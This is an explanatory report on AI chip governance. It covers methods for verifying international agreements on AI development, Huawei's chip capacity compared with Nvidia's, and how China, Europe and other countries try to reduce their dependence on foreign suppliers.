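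*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying. It concludes that the six together could eventually give states confidence in an agreement. However, states will probably be able to get around the three technical methods until there is much more research. The three that depend on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

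*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is similarly cautious about technology and finds that most of the methods need years of work. But it argues that on-site inspection can often replace them, so an agreement could start before the chips were ready if governments would admit inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more pessimistic about hardware. Of the 20 mechanisms it covers, those a treaty would need most are among the least developed, and it found no prototype of shared control over training runs.

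### Why would a rival agree?

The argument for these mechanisms is that they could make a government's promise to slow AI development believable. Two governments might both prefer to slow down, but neither will if it expects the other to race ahead in secret.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to work out when such a promise would hold. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side and count losing the race, or a catastrophe, as 0. Let W be the value of winning the race, c the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

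W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

If winning is worth W = 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is c = 10%, the agreement holds as long as p, the cheater's chance of winning, is below 74%. Quick detection would keep p close to 50%, because the other side could start racing too. But if a government values winning at 2, the limit on p falls to 56%, and even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. The model shows why early detection matters, but it can't predict what governments would do, because nobody can measure W or c.

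Aarne and Petrie use the same reasoning to compare reports with enforced rules. The advantage of enforced rules is that nobody can abandon them overnight. But a state that secretly found a way around them would escape the limits while its rivals' chips still enforced them, and it could refuse to sign any update that lifted the limits on its rivals. With reports alone, the rivals could respond as soon as they found out. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect an agreement based on reports to be more stable in most circumstances.

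Reporting is also politically easier for governments to accept than enforcement. China distrusted the H20 over an unproven kill switch, so it would hardly welcome a real one under foreign control. Even the American sponsors of the Chip Security Act deliberately did not require one. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that governments might see binding rules inside their chips as a violation of sovereignty, even if they had helped to write the rules.

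A licensing system would also be a valuable target for attackers. If k of n offices must sign each licence, a thief would need k keys to issue false licences, but someone who only wanted to stop the chips could disable n − k + 1 offices until the licences expired. In a 4-of-5 scheme with seven-day licences, that means disabling two offices for a week. Longer licences and a low threshold for renewals make this harder, but they also weaken the licence as a control. Petrie and colleagues propose letting small groups of chips and approved uses continue without a licence, which would limit the damage from an attack or an abusive government.

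None of these mechanisms would cover most chips already sold unless their owners agreed to install new firmware or attach new equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* describes hidden chips as the weakest point of any agreement. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

Satellites can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government actively hid its data centres. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days. Old chips wear out and fall behind, so this problem would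 shrink over several years, provided every new chip came under the agreement.

That condition depends on who makes the new chips. A state with its own advanced factories could leave an agreement by producing chips without the guarantee processor. Building up a large stock would take a while, so its rivals might have time to respond. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the concentration of chipmaking in a few countries will support such controls until between 2032 and 2036. A slow flexHEG programme that started now would finish in late 2034, and by then rivals might be able to make enough of their own chips to ignore it.

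## Can countries free themselves from control by foreign suppliers?

China is the only country trying to build its own version of the whole AI chip supply chain, and it is far from finished. Some Chinese data centres already use Chinese chips, which frees them from Nvidia's firmware, but the factories that make those chips still need foreign machines, and about a third of Huawei's 2026 output needs foreign memory. Most other countries can't attempt anything on this scale. They can own their data centres, split their purchases between suppliers or use open designs, but each of these removes only part of a foreign supplier's power.

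### How good are Huawei's chips?

According to Epoch AI, Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend in 4-bit calculations, and Nvidia's lead per chip will probably grow to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Converted into H100s, that is 880,000 against 23 million:

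880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of American production. The Institute for Progress expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips. Its next system connects up to 8,192 of them over its fastest network, while a standard Nvidia rack connects 72. But distant chips in the Huawei system have to share connections, so its speed depends heavily on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how well this works.

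### Factories, memory and lithography

Many of the processor dies in Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 relies much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC, and Huawei shrank each of its two dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies that work is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area. With an invented rate of 0.2 defects, the shares are

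e^(−0.2 × 6.65) ≈ 26% for the larger die, and

e^(−0.2 × 4.00) ≈ 45% for the smaller one.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin fits. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so SMIC will have to keep exposing each layer several times on older machines.

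SMIC has plenty of customers. It used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), and fifteen Chinese chip companies are competing for its 7-nanometre production lines (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*).

Memory limits Huawei's output even more. Epoch AI divides the 1.5 million chips of 2026 by the memory they use:

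- 750,000 have a slower kind of memory, which the Chinese company CXMT could supply.
- 430,000 have foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 have Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 have more recently smuggled HBM.

The stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will probably run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

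CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, although higher prices account for part of the increase (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, which is still less than Nvidia's estimated output in 2026.

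### What Chinese companies can do with these chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its power supply from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably contains. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

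The comparison covers two sites, not the two countries' totals. Horinger is also weak evidence of Chinese self-sufficiency, because it runs mostly on 910Cs, many of which contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. But foreign suppliers can no longer withhold the parts already installed there, and Huawei, not Nvidia, maintains the firmware.

Chinese chips are now good enough to run finished models for large numbers of users. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the average request was about 98,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the median wait for the start of an answer was 277 milliseconds. DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that input, so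 the chips had less work to do than requests of that length would normally require. The software DeepSeek released also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Training new models on Huawei chips has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has since said that its chips were used for part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Baptista of Reuters reported in April 2026. A Huawei-led team also says it carried out later-stage training of a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

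China's AI industry as a whole still depends heavily on Nvidia. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that Chinese AI companies get 24% of their computing power from Nvidia chips they rent abroad and another 22% from smuggled ones. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects that without rented chips, the time between its main releases would grow from six months to more than a year.

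### Is China avoiding foreign chips because it fears a remote shutdown?

By June 2026, China had discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. That month, Bloomberg's sources described a much larger draft plan, under which China would spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres and local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

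Most of this effort began before the public dispute over remote shutdown. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eleven years before its regulator accused Nvidia of hiding a backdoor in the H20. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) dates the change of attitude among Chinese technology companies to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List. The companies were then worried about losing their supplies.

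The same worry about foreign control probably still matters more. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional commission that Beijing may fear relying on technology that another country could cut off in a crisis, and that it knows AI models can contain hidden triggers. Fear of a shutdown seems to have affected which purchases Beijing restricted first, since the H20 warnings were strongest for government and security work.

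A Chinese cloud company that switches to Ascend chips runs firmware written by Huawei instead of Nvidia. The company still depends on a supplier whose code it can't fully inspect, though Beijing may consider the problem completely solved.

### European data centres and sovereign clouds

Europe has concentrated on owning the data centres. The best example is the JUPITER supercomputer in Jülich, which the European Union and Germany paid for. European institutions decide who may use it, and no foreign cloud company can cut off its users. But JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. If the US government barred Nvidia from supporting the machine, it would keep running, but its operators would have trouble getting security fixes and replacement chips.

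Europe also plans AI "gigafactories", which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. They would increase computing power in Europe, but filling them with Nvidia chips would also increase Europe's dependence on Nvidia. European chip factories won't reduce that dependence soon. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20% of world chip production by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a forecast of 11.7%, and most of those chips would be unsuitable for AI.

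"Sovereign cloud" contracts address control by the companies that run the services. Amazon opened a European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with staff who live in the EU and systems separate from the rest of its cloud. Amazon says the service could keep operating if its connections to the outside world failed. But Amazon still owns the service, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can require American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee the company would never have to give French data to the American authorities.

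Microsoft also promised European customers in April 2025 that it would fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and would keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. This commitment is unusual because it binds the supplier, but it would be slow to help. A court case could take months, while Nayara Energy lost its Microsoft services four days after the EU sanctioned it.

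A stronger arrangement puts a European company in charge. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, runs a cloud on Google's software. Google then can't simply disconnect a customer, but S3NS still needs Google's updates.

None of these arrangements removes the conditions on the chips themselves. Under the American remote-access rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre, in Europe or elsewhere, that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's stricter part, which requires a licence no matter who rents the chips, covers only Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told data-centre customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Local ownership can add conditions, since Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds,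 but not American ones, to run its monitoring software.

### Buying from both sides

A country could instead buy some chips from America and some from China, so that neither could stop all its computing. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of disabling its chips in a given year. A country with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything. If it divides its fleet equally between two, the chance of losing everything falls to

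0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%,

but the chance of losing at least half rises to

1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%.

The average loss is the same. The country is safer from a complete shutdown but more likely to suffer a partial one, and it has to maintain two sets of software.

Few countries can do this yet, because Huawei doesn't have enough chips to sell. In September, Shilov (2026) reported that Huawei had shelved plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand at home. By December, Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing abroad, according to TechNode. A foreign customer that rents these chips gets a second source of computing power, but Huawei can end the service much more easily than it could take back a chip it had sold.

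Washington also discourages countries from buying Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that companies using certain Ascend chips without a licence risked breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. The Emirati company G42 had to promise to remove Chinese equipment as part of its deal with Microsoft. A country that buys from both sides may therefore lose access to American chips because it uses Chinese ones.

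### RISC-V

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of the basic commands a processor understands. Anybody can design a processor for it without buying a licence from a company such as Arm, which could cancel the licence or forbid its transfer. The organisation that maintains the standard moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020, partly to reassure members who worried about trade restrictions. China has promoted RISC-V for years, and the EU is backing a €240 million project called DARE to develop RISC-V processors and an AI accelerator for supercomputers.

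But an instruction set is only a small part of a chip. A European company with a RISC-V accelerator would still need American design software and a foundry such as TSMC, and the US government can restrict access to both. It would also have to persuade AI developers to move away from Nvidia's CUDA software.

RISC-V, an open instruction set, doesn't prevent a vendor from altering the chip either. Nvidia has put small RISC-V processors inside its GPUs for years, and they run firmware that Nvidia signs. Nvidia still controls the chip, its code and its keys.

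### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Open root-of-trust designs address the power to alter a chip more directly. The root of trust checks everything else that runs on the machine, so a hidden fault there could undermine all the other protections. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC lead OpenTitan, a design for a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a design that fits inside a larger chip such as a GPU. Anyone can inspect the source of both designs for mistakes or backdoors.

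They also let the owner share control of the keys. On an OpenTitan chip, the manufacturer signs the first stage of the software, and the owner can install its own keys for later stages. When Caliptra's optional owner signature is used, even a vendor with remote access can't get an update past the root of trust without the owner's signature.

This is a real but narrow gain, because the GPU's main firmware is still closed. A buyer also can't be sure that the finished chip matches the published design. Comparing microscope pictures with a design requires the physical layout, and foundries usually keep the details of their standard circuits confidential. But a root of trust is tiny compared with a whole GPU, so inspecting it would take far less microscope time than the years needed for an entire Nvidia die.

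| Option | Denial | Conditions | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI chips in China | Removes Nvidia's power; leaves that of foreign toolmakers and memory makers | Removes Nvidia's terms; China can ignore most American rules at home | Passes from Nvidia to Huawei |
| Locally owned data centre with Nvidia chips | Leaves Nvidia's power over new chips, parts and updates | Leaves them, and may add monitoring | Removes a foreign cloud company's power; leaves Nvidia's |
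| Sovereign cloud | Makes sudden loss of service less likely; leaves the need for chips and updates | Adds promises by the supplier; leaves rules on chips | Limits the foreign cloud company if a local firm runs the service; leaves Nvidia's power |
| Buying from both sides | Makes a complete cutoff less likely | Exposes the buyer to both sides' rules | Limits each supplier to part of the fleet |
| RISC-V | Removes Arm's power only | Removes Arm's licence terms | Leaves it |
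| Open root of trust | Leaves it | Leaves them | Can require the owner's consent; leaves closed GPU firmware |

### Does mutual dependence restrain governments?

Some people argue that countries are safer if they continue to depend on each other, since a government that cuts off a rival will suffer too. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye pointed out that when dependence is uneven, the side that would lose much less can use the relationship to make threats. Dale Copeland, another political scientist, argues that trade encourages peace while a dependent country expects it to continue, but makes conflict more likely once that country expects to be cut off.

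The cutoffs of chip-design software and magnets in 2025 partly support the argument that mutual dependence restrains governments. Dependence didn't stop Washington or Beijing from imposing the cutoffs, but it shortened them, and both governments relented within three months.

It did even less to prevent the remote-access rule of November 2026. China had extended the suspension of its rare-earth controls ten days before the rule took effect, so Washington knew Beijing could bring them back. Washington went ahead anyway, and targeted the source of computing power that some Chinese developers relied on most. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and has since dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. The rule costs the United States relatively little while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can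 sell them to other buyers.

Countries with little to withhold also fared badly. According to 정, Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and the Emirati developer Damac cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

American policymakers also disagree about whether to sell China more chips in order to keep it dependent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that Chinese developers should keep building on American technology, because otherwise they will help Huawei improve its own. The Council on Foreign Relations replies that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, that much computing power is more than three times Huawei's output in 2026. Chips China already had would keep working after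 a cutoff, so each sale would also reduce the immediate harm Washington could threaten.

Huang is probably right that restrictions help Chinese suppliers find customers. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that 90.8% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from China. But selling more US chips to China might not reverse the shift to Chinese suppliers, because Beijing kept most of the H200s out even when Washington allowed their sale. Ma's article, published in a state-run newspaper, cites industry observers who expect the shift to continue whatever Washington does.

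If China succeeds, it will also have less to lose from a conflict. Some people in Taiwan call TSMC a "silicon shield", because a war would deprive China of the chips its industry needs. It is hard to test whether this has deterred Beijing, because China had already refrained from invading for decades before TSMC became important. But if the shield works, American export controls have already weakened it by stopping TSMC from making China's most advanced AI chips.

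Europe's best protection against an American cutoff may be ASML, since the United States can't make advanced chips without the company's machines. But a threat to withhold those machines would be hard to carry out. If the Netherlands stopped supplying and servicing machines for factories that make American chips, European data centres would eventually run short of the same chips, and ASML would lose some of its largest customers.
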